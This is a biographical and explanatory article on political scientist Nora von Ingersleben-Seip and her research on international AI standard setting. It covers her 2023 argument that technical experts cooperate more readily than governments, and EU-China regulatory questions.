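# Nora von Ingersleben-Seip: her career and her research on artificial intelligence standards

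## From technology companies in Asia to doctoral research in Munich

Nora von Ingersleben-Seip is a political scientist who studies how companies, engineers and governments make standards and rules for artificial intelligence (AI) across national borders. She worked in management at technology companies in Asia, did doctoral research at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and later became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam. Throughout her work, she asks when rivals agree on common rules for a technology and when they hold back. In *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023), she asked why technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on AI standards while governments are much less willing.

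### Education and business career

Nora von Ingersleben-Seip's author profile on The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, is the main public source on her career before academia. She holds an MSc in International Relations from the London School of Economics and an MBA from INSEAD, a business school with campuses in France and Singapore. She was Group Head of Online Marketing and Business Intelligence at Eatigo, a restaurant reservation platform that operates in several Asian countries, and Managing Director for Thailand at Ematic Solutions, an AI start-up. The profile has no dates for the degrees or the jobs and does not show which job came first. By about 2019 she was working on a dissertation in Munich.

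Both companies depended on standards, though writing them was not their business. A diner can book a table through an app only because the makers of the phone, the network and the restaurant's computer follow the same technical rules.

### What standards are and who writes them

A standard is a documented specification or rule for a product, process or practice. Most are voluntary, so a company may ignore one unless a law or contract requires it. A sheet of A4 paper, for example, fits printers, folders and envelopes from hundreds of manufacturers because they all work to the same dimensions, which began as a German standard. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The standard of standards* compares this paper format with two standards of the digital economy, TCP/IP, which computers use to exchange data over the internet, and SMTP, which carries email. TechTarget's *Global cooperation on tech standards is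 falling apart* points out that Wi-Fi and Bluetooth also rely on voluntary global standards. All these standards provide interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together.

Much of this work takes place in transnational standard-setting organizations, where technical experts, often from companies, draft the standards. Two of the oldest are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which send experts to committees. The experts draft a text, collect objections and revise it, and then the national bodies vote on it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, also publishes standards, but engineers and companies can take part in its work without going through a national delegation.

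ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, whose broad membership includes Germany, Egypt, Brazil, Canada and India. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) treats the committee as the model for a "globally inclusive" way of setting AI standards, as opposed to a deal centred on the United States and China.

By contrast, the members of international organizations such as UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are states, and diplomats or officials negotiate on their behalf. The difference between these two settings became central to von Ingersleben-Seip's later research.

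### Why political scientists treat standards as a form of power

Nearly everyone gains from having a common standard, but some gain more than others from the one a committee chooses. Suppose two companies have each developed a way to test how often an AI system makes errors. If a committee adopts the first company's method, that company carries on as before, while its competitor has to rebuild its tools and retrain its staff. If the method is patented, the competitor may also have to pay for a licence.

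World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base product regulations on existing international standards. A specification that engineers wrote for voluntary use can therefore determine which goods cross a border.

Lorenz (2021), in *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, argued that technical AI standards directly affect human rights and democracy as well as access to markets. Lorenz observed that European foreign policy makers were busy with AI at the United Nations and the OECD but absent from the places where experts wrote the technical standards. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had similarly warned in her 2020 State of the Union address that Europe risked having to follow standards set by others. Open Future's *Finding the path to a more open internet* (2024) discusses that speech.

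The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli had worked on this problem for years before AI standards became a topic. In their 2003 article "Setting International Standards: Technological Rationality or Primacy of Power?", they asked whether technical merit decides the outcome, which would leave politics little to explain, or power does, in which case the largest economies should usually win. They gave a more specific answer in their book *New Global Rulers: The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), which won the International Studies Association's prize for the best book in the field in 2013.

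Büthe and Mattli observe that governments have left much of global rule-making to private international bodies. ISO and IEC set rules for products, and the International Accounting Standards Board sets them for company accounts. These rules create winners and losers, because some firms must change what they do and others need not. Once a single body is recognised as the rule-maker, a dissatisfied firm cannot easily turn to another, so firms contest the rules inside that body's committees.

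Influence in an international standards body depends heavily on whether a firm learns early what the committee plans to discuss, while the draft can still be changed, and whether its country presents a coherent position. Both depend on domestic institutions. A country is well placed to act internationally if a single national body heads the domestic system, gathers the views of industry and passes information down. When many domestic organizations compete, information arrives late and the national position is harder to settle. Büthe and Mattli call a good match between the domestic system and the international body "institutional complementarity".

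In product standards, the United States has hundreds of competing standard-setting organizations under a loose national umbrella organization, an arrangement that fits poorly with ISO and IEC. Most European countries have one national body each, so their firms tend to have the advantage. The positions are reversed in accounting, where the United States has a single dominant standard-setter and European countries came to the international board with separate national traditions. American economic size alone cannot explain weakness in one field and strength in the other, which makes the comparison persuasive.

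The theory applies less well to a young technology such as AI. It works best where one organization has clear authority over a subject, but several bodies have been writing AI standards at once. It also explains who gains influence inside a committee better than it explains why geopolitical rivals join the same one. Von Ingersleben-Seip took up a question close to this second problem.

It has become more pressing since the book appeared. China has adopted a long-term standardization strategy, and the United States now intervenes more in a field it used to leave largely to industry. TechTarget quoted Agatha Kratz of the research firm Rhodium Group, who blames tensions among the United States, Europe and China for the rise of new standard-setting organizations that are less open and collaborative.

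### Doctoral research with Tim Büthe

Büthe moved to Munich in 2016 from Duke University in the United States to become professor of international relations. In its summary of his research, the Technical University of Munich puts "technical" in quotation marks when it refers to the standards he studies, which suggests he thinks they are never purely technical. His group there also works on technology governance, which the university describes as governance both "of and by" new technologies such as AI and digital platforms.

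The best evidence that von Ingersleben-Seip belonged to this group is Büthe's CV (*Tim Büthe*, Technical University of Munich, about 2019), which lists her among the doctoral candidates whose committees he chaired or co-chaired. She was then working on her dissertation, titled "Technology Governance and the Regulatory State", with funding from the EU research project TRIGGER.

A regulatory state steers the economy mainly by making and enforcing rules for private firms, often through specialised agencies, instead of owning industries or spending public money. Büthe was working on the same idea at the time. His CV lists a forthcoming introduction, with Sandra Lavenex and Omar Serrano, to a journal issue on the rise of the regulatory state, and a manuscript with Moohyung Cho on South Korea's shift from adopting competition rules to promoting them. Von Ingersleben-Seip's working title applied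 the idea to technology, but it does not specify which technologies or countries she meant to study, or what she expected to find.

Büthe had another doctoral candidate interested in standards, Abdel Alshadafan, who was writing on the political economy of technical standards. For a conference in China in November 2018, he and Büthe had prepared a paper on gaps in what political scientists knew about standardization.

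TRIGGER stood for "Trends in Global Governance and Europe's Role". The EU funded it with a €2,492,000 grant from Horizon 2020, its research programme at the time. According to *Refining the role of EU institutions*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, 14 partners were to spend 36 months giving EU institutions knowledge and tools to increase their influence in global governance. The project's usual term for this was "actorness", roughly the EU's capacity to act coherently in world politics. One group of researchers built an atlas of the EU's part in global governance, another studied emerging technologies, a third worked on foresight and public engagement, and a fourth handled communication.

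TUM's sub-project, "Standards-Based Governance of Information and Communications Technology", had a budget of €133,000, about 5 per cent of the whole grant. Its subject was in Büthe's field and matched the theme of von Ingersleben-Seip's dissertation.

### The 2020 paper on open standards

Von Ingersleben-Seip's first listed publication came out of this project. She wrote it with Büthe, as first author. Her University of Amsterdam staff page, *N.A. (Nora) von Ingersleben Seip MBA*, lists it as a "Review of Current Governance Regimes and EU Initiatives Concerning Open Standards and OSS". According to the rest of its title, the review also covers how these affect competition and innovation.

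Open-source software (OSS) is software whose source code anyone may inspect, change and pass on. An open standard is one that anyone may obtain and implement, and the process of writing it is usually open to participants too. Definitions differ on whether an open standard may carry licence fees. A company that sells a program can add a patent fee to the price of each copy, but volunteers who give a program away have no income from the copies and no record of how many exist. A standard with licence fees may therefore be unusable in much open-source software, even if any company that pays can implement it.

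The EU had been arguing over this point for years. Some member states required their public administrations to use open standards, which they defined as royalty-free. The Commission took a different course when it revised the European Interoperability Framework, its guidance on how public services' computer systems should work together. The blog post *EC Takes One Step Forward, Two Steps Back in Openness* welcomed the framework's support for standards that suit open-source software but objected to the new definition of open standards. Its author suspected that the software industry had pressed for this definition to protect the value of patents.

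An open standard lets newcomers build products that work with everyone else's, which makes it harder for established firms to lock in their customers. Patent holders argue that without fees they would have less reason to invest in research or to offer their best techniques to a standards committee.

Shortly before the TRIGGER paper, there was still little evidence on how standard-setting organizations and open-source communities work together. In a study for the Commission's research service, Thumm (2019) examined how the two deal with each other, using 20 case studies, a survey, an expert workshop and a literature review. Thumm noted that policy makers assumed closer collaboration would benefit both, but that no one fully understood how intellectual property rules affected their ability or willingness to cooperate.

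It is harder to establish what von Ingersleben-Seip and Büthe concluded. CORDIS's *TRends In Global Governance and Europe’s Role*, the project's list of results, includes their review as a public working paper from 2020. The list describes the contents of some other papers, but for this one it only repeats the title. *Digital technology and EU governance (2019-2022)*, from the research centre IRGC, shows that TRIGGER's technology group, which the centre led, aimed to produce policy recommendations on open-source standards, among other things. It does not connect any particular recommendation with the Munich paper.

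The technology group divided its work by subject, according to the same list of results. Aengus Collins, Marie-Valentine Florin and three colleagues wrote the parallel review on AI, and Juri Mattila covered distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains. Von Ingersleben-Seip's signed contribution to TRIGGER was on standards and software, not AI. TUM also produced a working paper in 2020 on public and private governance in the EU, in fields that included agriculture and electrotechnical standards. CORDIS lists only the university as its author, so it is unclear whether she worked on it.

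The subject has stayed on the EU's agenda. A 2026 document from the Council of the EU proposes measuring progress partly by how many open-source organizations and experts take part in European standardisation work.

### The dissertation

The public record of the dissertation is incomplete. Büthe's CV was written while the work was still under way and gives only the working title, which may have changed. Alshadafan's working title, "The Political Economy of Technical Standards", was replaced by one about governance and inclusiveness at the IEC. The new title appears under 2023 in the Technical University of Munich's *Dissertationen an der TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology*, which covers 2021 to 2025. Ernesto Cruz Ruiz, another of Büthe's candidates, is listed under the same year.

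Von Ingersleben-Seip's absence from the list is not evidence that she left the doctorate unfinished, because the list covers only one school, which TUM founded on 1 October 2021. It would not include a thesis from before that date or from another part of the university.

Her online profiles also leave it unclear whether she has finished her doctorate. The Conversation lists her as a postdoctoral researcher, which normally requires a doctorate, but also lists her Munich fellowship as current. Her University of Amsterdam page lists an MBA and no doctoral title, though it may be out of date. None of these sources gives the dissertation's final title, its completion date or the names of its examiners.

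She continued to work with Büthe after TRIGGER's first papers. In 2022 they and three other scholars wrote the introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy* on the governance of AI. Her own article on AI standards followed a year later.

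## Why experts cooperate on AI standards when governments do not

### AI governance as "herding cats"

The special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy* came out in November 2022. Von Ingersleben-Seip edited it with Büthe, Christian Djeffal, Christoph Lütge and Sabine Maasen. Its five research articles cover the power of digital platforms, public opinion on AI, national AI strategies, private rules on AI ethics, and self-driving cars. The editors thank the participants of a workshop on governing new technologies that she helped organise in Bavaria in February 2020.

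In *Governing AI*, their introduction to the issue, Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues (2022) define AI as systems that take in information from their surroundings, relate it algorithmically to stored data and carry out a wide variety of tasks with some autonomy, meaning without continuous human intervention. Such systems can also learn, which allows them to support or even improve on human decisions, though in 2022 the five authors thought this was true only of well-specified tasks.

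The definition matters because legal rights can depend on it. German works council members told Büthe that employers' associations wanted a narrow definition in the EU's planned AI Act. It would have covered only the machine-learning components of a system, so employers would not have had to be as open with their staff about the rest.

The authors give several reasons why AI is hard to govern. It needs large amounts of data, so someone has to decide who may use which data. Detailed medical histories could help researchers find treatments for rare diseases, but a lender that considers a person's neighbourhood may perpetuate old inequalities. AI is good at finding solutions but cannot decide on its own what it should optimise, so people still have to choose between competing values. It also works with technologies as different as chatbots and robotic exoskeletons, and a rule that suits one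 may not suit another.

The comparison with herding cats refers to AI's capacity to learn. Lawmakers struggle to keep up with any new technology, but AI systems also adapt on their own, increasingly faster than humans can. Ideally, regulators would revise their rules as new uses appeared. Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman argue in the same issue that regulators have too little time for this, because early choices about a technology are hard to reverse.

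Büthe and colleagues list many actors that are nonetheless trying to govern AI: governments, companies, private-sector bodies, civil society organizations, academics and initiatives that bring several of these groups together. These actors' tools include norms, standards, guidelines, policies and laws. Büthe and colleagues suggest "hard" rules (laws and regulations) for critical applications and "soft" rules, such as ethics codes, for others. A dominant platform company can also create a de facto standard through its own practices, without any negotiation. Graeme Auld and colleagues found that companies first supported private ethics initiatives partly to fend off legislation, and that more of them now try to influence it.

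The introduction ends with a research agenda. One proposal is to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the technology itself. A government could loosen its restrictions on analysing health data but forbid insurers to refuse people on health grounds. The authors also consider whether the digital world will split into American, Chinese and perhaps European blocs, which might still share a technical infrastructure while their applications and content diverged. They cite von Ingersleben-Seip's then-forthcoming research on why cooperation is easier at the technical level.

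### The puzzle in the 2023 article

Von Ingersleben-Seip published *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* as sole author in the peer-reviewed journal *Review of Policy Research* in January 2023. Ideas on Europe's *Politics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a collection of nine articles that starts with the effects of AI on disadvantaged groups and ends with global standard setting. Her article is probably one of the nine.

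She compares transnational standard-setting organizations, where technical experts from the United States and China readily collaborate on technical AI standards, with international organizations, where governments are much less willing to collaborate on global ethical AI standards. The two countries are rivals in both settings, so their rivalry alone cannot explain the difference.

Technical and ethical work on AI had produced very different results at the time. In July 2022, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 22989, which defines basic AI concepts and terms. In *Global Standard-Setting for Artificial Intelligence*, Bello y Villarino (2023) called ISO and IEC's joint work the only international effort so far to have delivered a text of global character. UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but without the United States.

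Von Ingersleben-Seip considers shared standards vital for any global framework for governing AI. She expects such a framework to lower transaction costs, the costs of making and carrying out deals. She also expects it to reduce the risk of AI systems that threaten human rights and fundamental freedoms.

### Members, issues and games

She explains the pattern with three variables: an organization's members, the issues it works on, and the "games" the members play when they try to set standards. In game theory, a game is any situation in which each side's result depends partly on what the others choose. The article's abstract lists the variables without explaining how each one works, but other research on standards suggests plausible mechanisms.

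Who sits on a committee affects what its members want and how they argue. ISO expects committee members to discuss problems rationally and scientifically, as Bjørkholt notes in *The Politics of International Standardization* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Oslo. The members' employers often also have a commercial reason to agree, since compatible products can reach more markets. Diplomats, by contrast, have to defend an agreement at home, where a concession to a rival may be unpopular whatever its technical merits.

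Some issues give experts more to disagree about than others. Two engineers can settle on a definition of "training data" without giving up any principle. Fairness is harder to agree on, as Roberts and Ziosi (2025) learned when they interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. One expert mentioned the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a selection process as suspect if a protected group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate. If an AI tool shortlists 50 of every 100 men, it should therefore shortlist at least 40 of every 100 women. According to this expert, using a system that followed such a standard would be illegal in the United Kingdom because of the country's equality law.

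The following payoffs, which do not come from her article, illustrate why the game matters. Two experts must each choose data format A or B. The first already uses A and the second already uses B. Two governments, by comparison, disagree about values, and each would rather have no agreement than accept the other's terms. The first number in each cell is the first side's payoff.

| Outcome | Experts choosing a format | Governments disputing values |
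|---|---|---|
| Both accept the first side's option | 3, 2 | 3, −1 |
| Both accept the second side's option | 2, 3 | −1, 3 |
| No agreement | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The experts are in a coordination game. They prefer different formats, but if one is certain to choose A, the other gets 2 points by also choosing A and nothing by choosing B. Once they have agreed, neither gains by breaking the agreement alone, so a voluntary standard can last without enforcement.

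The experts still need a way to reach agreement. If they cannot talk and both choose at random, the game theory solution is for each to pick their own format three times out of five. Their choices then match only 48 per cent of the time, and each earns 1.2 points on average. In a committee, even the expert who gives way earns 2 points.

The governments have no such reason to give way. Each is better off insisting on its own terms, whatever the other does, so they both end up with nothing. An agreement would create a joint gain of 2 points, and the winner could in theory compensate the loser, though this is easier in a dispute about tariffs than in one about rights.

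Governments can also choose wording vague enough for each to interpret in its own way. This would help to explain how Büthe and colleagues, in their 2022 introduction, could report both a near-global consensus on five ethical principles (transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy) and a striking lack of cooperation between governments on AI ethics.

Von Ingersleben-Seip concludes from what she calls a "preliminary empirical analysis" that actors, issues and games all affect the prospects for cooperation. She does not claim to show how much each one contributes.

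### Can the effects of membership and issue be separated?

Von Ingersleben-Seip compares experts negotiating technical standards with governments negotiating ethical ones. Because both the negotiators and the type of standard differ, the comparison alone cannot show which of them explains the difference in cooperation. Examining experts who work on ethical issues and governments that work on technical ones helps separate the two explanations.

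Experts do write standards on ethical subjects, and Roberts and Ziosi list several on bias in AI systems from ISO, IEC and IEEE. But many of their interviewees doubted that standards bodies were equipped for such work, because their procedures require members to state disagreements in technical terms. One ISO/IEC report deals with this by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, without directly addressing fairness. This suggests that experts sometimes agree on an ethical question by turning it into a technical one. The work is harder even though the participants are still experts, which suggests that the subject of a standard affects cooperation independently of who takes part.

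ISO also works differently when the subject is social. Bjørkholt compared its "physical" standards, on products and materials, with its "societal" ones, on matters such as sustainability and management. Committees with more regionally diverse members produced more societal standards, while those with members from countries with more research expertise produced more physical ones. Unlike von Ingersleben-Seip, Bjørkholt made the comparison within a single organization, but measured who took part and what they produced, not how easily they agreed.

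There is less evidence on how governments handle technical issues. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose members are states, has published standards for integrating AI into communications networks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found that official documents in both the United States and China call for standardized ways of evaluating AI systems. Wanting standards falls far short of agreeing on them, but this overlap suggests that governments, too, find technical subjects easier to agree on.

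Membership also seems to matter. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. Their governments have cooperated much less, and the two presidents did not discuss AI at a summit until 2023. However, researchers can write a paper together without committing to a common rule, so this evidence supports her argument only indirectly.

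The game is less clearly a separate cause, because the payoffs in the table depend on who is choosing and what they are choosing about. If membership and issue together determine the game, it only describes how they produce cooperation. It would be a separate cause if the organization's own rules, such as those on voting, changed what the members stood to gain.

### Politics in technical committees

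Technical standards can be political even when experts cooperate on them. *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* uses examples from the EU, China and the United States to argue that standards are neither objective nor neutral, because the people who write them make choices about values under political and economic pressure.

Even an ordinary coordination game can be expensive for the losers. Bjørkholt recounts how ISO standardized the shipping container in the 1960s. The committee approved lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, none of which matched the 24-foot and 35-foot boxes of the original container companies. Trade gained enormously from a common size, but those companies had to pay to convert.

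Governments sometimes take up such disputes themselves. In 2003 China planned to require all wireless devices sold there to use WAPI, its own alternative to the security standard used with Wi-Fi. The United States and others attacked the plan as a trade barrier, and the conflict nearly reached the World Trade Organization, according to *Strategic technology competition revisited* by Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin. In 2006, after intense lobbying by both sides, ISO's members voted for the rival standard from IEEE. China accepted Wi-Fi but still requires WAPI in government departments. Although the subject was as technical as any AI standard, the two governments fought over it because it concerned surveillance and market access.

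Bjørkholt also tested whether such cases are exceptions, using data on ISO negotiations from 2004 to 2021. Bjørkholt measured a committee's speed by the number of pages it produced per day between the approval of a project and the registration of the finished standard for publication. Committees whose members charged each other high tariffs worked more slowly, and those with many military allies among their members worked faster. Other signs of political distance had weaker effects or none. Differences in how countries voted at the United Nations, for example, had practically no effect.

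These results fit a milder version of von Ingersleben-Seip's argument, in which political conflict slows experts down without stopping them. They do not measure how often conflict stops experts altogether, because speed can be calculated only for finished standards. The data also cover all of ISO's subjects rather than AI alone, and they end before ISO and IEC published their AI terminology.

Another difficulty, which Roberts and Ziosi raise, is that one company's language model can work without being compatible with another's, whereas railways need a common gauge. Most AI standards deal with safety, ethics or differences between national rules, and companies have less reason to adopt those without outside pressure. Interviewees said that OpenAI, for example, was largely absent from the process. Failing to agree may harm an AI company much less than it harms the two experts with incompatible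 formats in the illustration. Committee members may therefore find it easy to cooperate partly because they are free to ignore the result.

The line between experts and governments is also not always clear. ISO's member for China is the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency. According to the Dutch research institute Clingendael, the Chinese government promotes companies and experts as key players in standard-setting organizations. An engineer on a committee may therefore pursue professional, commercial and national aims at once.

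### Do agreements between governments count against her?

Governments did agree on a recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 UNESCO member states, including China, adopted in November 2021. But in the 2022 introduction, von Ingersleben-Seip and her co-authors wrote that the agreement was "not truly global" because the United States had not joined it, and that the absence of a major AI power had limited its influence.

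This answer is only partly convincing. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, before the negotiations began and for reasons unrelated to AI. Its absence shows how political quarrels can weaken an organization of states, but it doesn't show that the US government rejected the recommendation's ethics. Moreover, the leaders of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, endorsed a set of AI principles in 2019.

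None of these texts is legally binding, and all are general enough to leave governments plenty of freedom. They show that rival governments can agree on ethical language, but a few such declarations do not refute von Ingersleben-Seip's claim that governments are much less willing to cooperate than experts are.

Governments do not always split between China and the West. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 60 countries signed a declaration calling for a global dialogue on AI governance. According to Table.Media's *AI agreement* (2025), China and Germany signed it and the United States did not.

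### Cooperation since 2023

Later researchers have used their own frameworks, so the studies discussed here do not directly test her three variables. The experts have continued their work, and by 2025 the ISO/IEC committee on AI had 45 participating and 25 observing member countries. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees called AI the most diverse standards process they had ever taken part in. But richer countries had much larger delegations, and members from the Global South often abstained from votes.

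Political conditions for cooperation have worsened. In May 2023 the US government published its first national standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies. It still supported leadership by experts but began to treat standards as a security matter. Zhu and colleagues report that Chinese proposals now meet more scepticism in international standards organizations, and that US-Chinese competition has limited what China can achieve there.

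China's government has responded partly by encouraging companies to spread their technology through open-source AI, which developers elsewhere can adopt without a committee's approval. It also directs more of its standards diplomacy towards the Global South, through the BRICS group and its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Zhu and colleagues think the second Trump administration's coercive treatment of US allies may give China new opportunities, because it has made the choice between American and Chinese standards less clear-cut for other countries.

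These developments show a limit of the 2023 explanation, which deals with cooperation inside an organization. Experts can cooperate well in each of several organizations and still produce competing standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and finds that companies are unsure which ones to follow.

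Meanwhile, governments have begun to compete over the organizations themselves. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares a body that China has proposed with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020. The partnership refers to human rights and its members' shared democratic values, while China's organization would be open to any sovereign state, whatever its political system.

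## Research on Europe and China in Amsterdam, and later roles

### The RegulAite project

As a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, von Ingersleben-Seip worked on RegulAite, a project on how the EU can make effective AI rules that serve the public when other powers dominate the technology. According to her profile on The Conversation, she mainly studied how and when the EU should work with China on designing and enforcing such rules.

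Daniel Mügge, a political economist at the university, leads the project. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funds it with a €1.5 million Vici grant. ACES (2022), the university's centre for European studies, announced the grant in March 2022. According to an interview with Mügge that AIhub republished, the research was to start that September and last five years, which would take it to autumn 2027.

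The project builds on an idea Mügge calls regulatory interdependence. A government has legal authority over AI on its own territory, but the effect of its rules depends heavily on what powerful foreign governments and companies do. For example, an EU rule might oblige companies to document the data behind a hiring tool. If the tool runs on a foreign model whose maker will not disclose its data, European regulators have to ban the tool or accept less complete documentation. In *Regulatory interdependence in AI*, Mügge argues that most jurisdictions end up following rules made elsewhere, whatever their formal authority. He had made a similar point to AISSR (2022), the university's social science research institute, naming China and the United States as the biggest players.

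Mügge suggested that the EU might respond by following the American approach for some AI applications, seeking global agreements on others and developing its own rules for the rest.

The answer to von Ingersleben-Seip's question could be similarly selective. The EU could work with China on some subjects and avoid others, and it could cooperate on designing a rule without cooperating on its enforcement. Investigating a company together would take far more trust than agreeing on a test for chatbots, because the two governments would have to exchange evidence about the company rather than drafts of the test.

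It is unclear from her listed publications which subjects she would choose for cooperation with China. The latest entry on her University of Amsterdam staff page is the 2023 article on standards, and her Conversation profile shows no articles. The 2023 article found that experts from rival countries were more willing to cooperate than their governments were, so technical subjects would be an obvious place to start, but she is not on record as recommending this to the EU.

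### Arguments about cooperation with China

The EU and China both use technical standards to limit the risks of AI, but with different aims. European harmonised standards have to turn the AI Act's protection of health, safety and fundamental rights into requirements that a company can check. According to the French research institute Ifri, the Chinese government wants to keep control of AI without holding back its companies, and aims to lead the world in AI standards. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, add that China claims to champion a "people-centered" approach that respects state sovereignty, and that it explicitly wants to make international rules rather than follow those made by others.

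John Seaman, who wrote Ifri's analysis in late 2024, still thought common standards were necessary at the most basic technical level, because cooperation on AI safety depends on them. For example, regulators in Brussels and Beijing cannot compare two reports on a model's failures if the laboratories counted failures differently.

In *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation*, an interview that the Swedish think tank ISDP published in July 2026, Tom Abram discusses technical safety and the labelling of AI-generated content as possible common ground. Both the EU and China require labels on certain AI-generated content. If they used the same hidden marker, platforms on each side could recognise synthetic videos from the other, even if the two sides disagreed about which videos platforms should remove. Abram also sees deeper differences between them over norms, including the authority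 of the state.

An opinion piece in China Daily (2025) proposed that the EU and China coordinate their technical standards for AI. It presented cheap, capable models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek as an opportunity for Europe. Because China Daily is state-owned, the piece is better evidence of Chinese interest in coordination than of its value to Europe.

Gómez-Hernández and García García, writing in Agenda Pública, take the opposite view. They accept that cooperation is possible in theory but think structural differences are pushing the EU and China towards rivalry. The two differ in their systems of government, the way they organise their markets and their geopolitical alignment. Europe is also weak in frontier AI, and the confrontation between the United States and China forces it to align with a bloc. Gómez-Hernández and García García think Donald Trump's international policies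 make this worse.

Recent European policy supports their reading. In *EU*, a chapter of a report by a network of European think tanks, Arcesati (2026) points out that the EU has excluded Chinese organizations from large parts of its research programme, Horizon Europe, and that national governments now examine Chinese investments in high-tech sectors more closely. But governments cannot quickly undo the deep ties between European and Chinese science and business, according to Arcesati.

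Rivalry is a strong argument against a broad partnership but a weaker one against a narrow technical agreement. American and Chinese experts still sit on the same ISO/IEC committee on AI, although their governments are open rivals. However, an agreement with China could damage the EU's relations with Washington even if its content, such as a common format for labels, were harmless.

### How the EU tries to control AI standards

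Some of Europe's AI standards come from international committees, where European experts work with Chinese ones even without an agreement between the EU and China. Mügge and Orla Hennessy, a doctoral candidate at the University of Amsterdam, studied how the EU tries to keep control of this system. RegulAite funded the study, but von Ingersleben-Seip did not co-write it.

The AI Act sets only general requirements for high-risk AI systems. In May 2023 the European Commission finalised a request for standards that would supply the details in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The work went mainly to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, whose joint committee on AI has more than 1,000 experts. If a finished standard passes an assessment, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the cited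 standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

CEN and CENELEC can write a standard themselves or adopt one from ISO and IEC, with or without changes. In November 2025, about 20 of the 82 AI standards that ISO and IEC had published or were developing overlapped with the European work plan.

Hennessy and Mügge describe the EU's problem as a "delegation dilemma". Standards bodies have technical expertise that lawmakers lack, and they can update a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. But some of their decisions, such as how much bias an AI system may have, are political.

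To see how the EU deals with this, Hennessy and Mügge compared CEN-CENELEC, ISO/IEC and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). They analysed more than 50 documents and held ten off-the-record interviews between October 2024 and March 2025. They distinguish between authority that the EU grants and authority that it enlists. The EU gave CEN, CENELEC and ETSI the exclusive right to develop harmonised standards, which it could in principle take back. ISO and IEC already had authority and could carry on without EU recognition, though they would lose some credibility.

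| Body | AI standards published or in development, November 2025 | Source of authority | Main EU influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC | 40, including 31 planned as harmonised standards | EU grants it | Requests, funding, final assessment |
| ETSI | 56, apparently none planned as harmonised standards | EU grants it | Funding, rules on decision-making |
| ISO/IEC | 82 | EU enlists it | Recognition, persuasion, a liaison role without a vote |

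Some of the EU's influence comes from persuasion. An EU expert group promoted the idea of "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and the term now appears in OECD recommendations and ISO/IEC documents.

The EU has treated ETSI more harshly. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes there than the bodies representing all of its stakeholders. A change in EU law that year reserved decisions on standards requested by the Commission for national standards bodies, and the Commission gave ETSI only a secondary role in its request for AI standards. ETSI changed its rules in response. Its funding from the EU and the European Free Trade Association also fell, from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Neither side has publicly explained the drop, so it may be unrelated to the dispute.

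Independent consultants normally check whether a harmonised standard fits the law, but the Commission is assessing AI standards itself. It says its officials also follow the drafting "much more than usual". Two members of the European committee told Hennessy and Mügge that Commission officials had weighed in on drafts that did not fit the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge could not verify this and do not count it among the tactics they observed.

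ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, illustrates why European officials are cautious. It treats risk as operational risk, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The standard also applies to organizations and their processes, while the Act regulates products. A company could therefore follow the standard without meeting the Act's requirements. European committee members judged the standard's definition of risk insufficient, and work has begun on amending the standard. Any technical agreement with China could run into the same problem if the two sides used a word such as "risk" to mean different things.

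In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took the more drastic step of suspending their normal consensus process for six badly delayed drafts and giving them to a small drafting group. National bodies from Europe and the United States raised concerns. Hennessy and Mügge call the measures unprecedented. They do not establish that the Commission pressed for the measures, but argue that doing so would have gone well beyond its remit.

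Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has more ways to influence standards than its reputation suggests, but that using them too aggressively could damage the legitimacy of European standardization. Their evidence is stronger on which tactics the EU has used than on how much those tactics changed the standards. Committees negotiate confidentially, so the study relies partly on second-hand accounts.

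The EU has much less control over ISO and IEC, where European and Chinese experts meet. It cannot supervise their daily work or guarantee civil society groups a place. For example, some ISO and IEC committees have rejected requests from the European Trade Union Confederation to take part as a liaison organization. Hennessy and Mügge recommend that Europe's national standards bodies coordinate their international work more closely. Their interviewees suggested that the EU holds back partly because it does not want to anger participants from outside Europe.

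### Later roles

Von Ingersleben-Seip's last documented post is the postdoctoral position in Amsterdam. Her staff page there lists publications up to 2023, but neither that page nor her profile on The Conversation shows when she started or whether she still holds the position. No available source confirms that she has held a post at the University of Oxford or its Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.
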